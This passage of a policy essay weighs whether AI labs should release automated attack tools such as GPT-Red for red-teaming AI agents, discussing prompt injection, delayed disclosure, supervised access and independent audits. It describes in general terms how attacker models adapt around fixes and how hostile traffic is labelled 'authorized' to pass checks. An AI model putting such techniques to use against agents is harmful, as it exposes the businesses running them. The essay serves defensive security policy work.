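| 5 times | 80% |

If the tool is another toolkit like garak, m is probably close to 1, because thieves already have similar tools. Release is then worthwhile even if only a few careful companies act on it. If the tool is a much better attack tool than anything public, most companies would have to act quickly for release to be worthwhile.

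Deciding whether to release an attack tool is harder when repairs are incomplete. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra cut successful attacks by about two thirds in Gray Swan's test. If that is the best available repair, a tool that more than triples the risk will increase theft even if every company upgrades.

Companies vary widely in how fast they fix flaws. OpenAI took no more than a day to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Lisichkin reported the first flaw in Google's repository on 2 June, and Google had fixed it before the findings came out on 3 August. But over the weekend after the discovery, the same project added a new agent with a similar weakness. If a Google project can repeat a mistake this quickly, a small firm with no security staff will probably do worse. The NCSC found that ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks it saw, which is also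 discouraging because so many organisations hadn't taken them.

Besides learning where their own products fail, defenders can use public attack tools to study how the tools behave and where to interrupt them. *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, advice from the security consultancy TrustedSec on running ARTEX and related tools, covers this. The FBI could publish signs of an ARTEX attack partly because investigators had copies of the tool to examine. But The Hacker News reports that such lists go out of date almost as fast as they appear, because attackers change the code and replace blocked addresses within minutes. Prompt injections are even harder to recognise, since the next one may share no wording with the last.

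Small defenders need some attack tools, but not all of them. If a firm has never tested its agent, garak, Promptfoo or PIMiner will find most of the problems the firm can fix. It would benefit from GPT-Red only after fixing the problems those tools find.

### Results that outsiders can't repeat

A serious drawback of keeping an attack tool secret is that outsiders can't check the developer's claims. They can't rerun OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with people while giving both sides equal practice, look for invalid successes, or test whether GPT-Red does as well against Claude. They also can't check the 0.05% success rate for direct injections against GPT-5.6, which would be much weaker evidence of security if GPT-Red had an obvious blind spot.

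A developer also has a commercial interest in keeping its attacker secret and in how the tests turn out. If the attacker rarely succeeds, that helps the developer sell its agents, and secrecy denies rivals a useful tool. OpenAI's worry about criminals may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell how much each motive matters. If GPT-Red's attacks also work on other companies' agents, those companies can defend against only the kinds of attack that OpenAI chooses to describe.

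Publishing a fixed set of attacks would let outsiders repeat part of the test at fairly low risk. However, the set would quickly become less useful, as the human-written attacks from the public contest did. To test an agent against an attacker that learns, testers need access to the attacker itself.

An attacker model's ability to adapt also makes it dangerous to release. If OpenAI published 1,000 successful attack emails, other developers could train their agents to resist them. If it published GPT-Red's weights, a thief could wait until developers had fixed their agents and then use GPT-Red to look for a way around the fix. The objection to releasing weights is therefore much stronger than the objection to releasing attacks, although the weights would also be far more useful to an honest tester.

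### Waiting until the repair

One compromise is to publish after the owner has fixed the problem. Lisichkin waited two months and then published a detailed account, including the text of the attack. This works well when the flaw is in a single product whose owner can fix it. Other projects can then check whether they have made the same mistake.

It is less effective for an injection that works on many models. OpenAI might stop an attack on GPT-5.6 while thousands of companies still run agents on older or cheaper models. Attacks made for weak models often fail on stronger ones, but that doesn't protect a bakery whose agent uses the weak model. Developers could describe the kind of attack immediately so that others can look for it, but withhold working examples until the main affected models resist them or a fixed deadline passes.

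Delaying the release of a trained attacker's weights helps only if similar attackers have become common by then. GPT-Red rarely succeeds against GPT-5.6, but it broke nearly every earlier model it faced. Owners whose agents still run on those earlier models would be exposed on the day its weights were released.

### Access without a copy

A laboratory can also let selected people use a dangerous tool without giving them a copy. So far, developers have mostly given this kind of access to the systems being tested. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent so that CAISI's experts could learn how the system was built, and they later attacked the released product. Ahmad and colleagues treat the choice of testers and the level of access as separate decisions, and a company could make the same two decisions about an attacker model.

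The bakery's software company might prove that it controls an agent, and the laboratory would then run GPT-Red against a copy of the agent and send the company a report on the failures. The laboratory could limit the number of attempts, keep a record and cut off anyone who misused the service, none of which is possible once the weights are public.

Commercial services already work in roughly this way. Agent Security Index lists one, Enkrypt AI, with plans at $149 and $1,499 a month. A month on the cheaper plan costs about as much as one hour of the expert testing described earlier, so price alone needn't exclude a small firm. But whoever runs the attacker will learn about its customers' weaknesses, and a company may not want to reveal its own to a competing laboratory.

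Vetting can also fail. Greig reports Amazon's finding that ARTEX users stole credentials for AI models and used those models to search for more credentials. A thief could also use a stolen account to enter a vetted service. Claims of permission aren't enough either. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) warns that hostile traffic may carry labels such as "authorized". The service should therefore check that the customer controls the target for every test, instead of checking the customer once.

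The same arrangement would make results from an unreleased attack tool easier to trust. OpenAI could let an independent auditor run GPT-Red on scenarios the auditor chose, against agents from several developers, and publish the success rates without the attacks. The auditor could also give human testers equal practice. This would answer most of the doubts about OpenAI's figures while keeping the weights private, as long as OpenAI couldn't veto the auditor's report.

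On the present evidence, laboratories should publish their findings, along with code for search methods that add little to existing tools. They should keep the weights of exceptionally strong attack models private but offer supervised access to them, including to auditors and rival developers. The case for withholding the weights weakens as public tools improve. Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Sabin that open models are "getting close to frontier-level capabilities", so public models may match a private attack model within a few model generations. A laboratory could have an outside tester compare its attack model with the best public one every six months, and reconsider withholding the weights once the difference is small.
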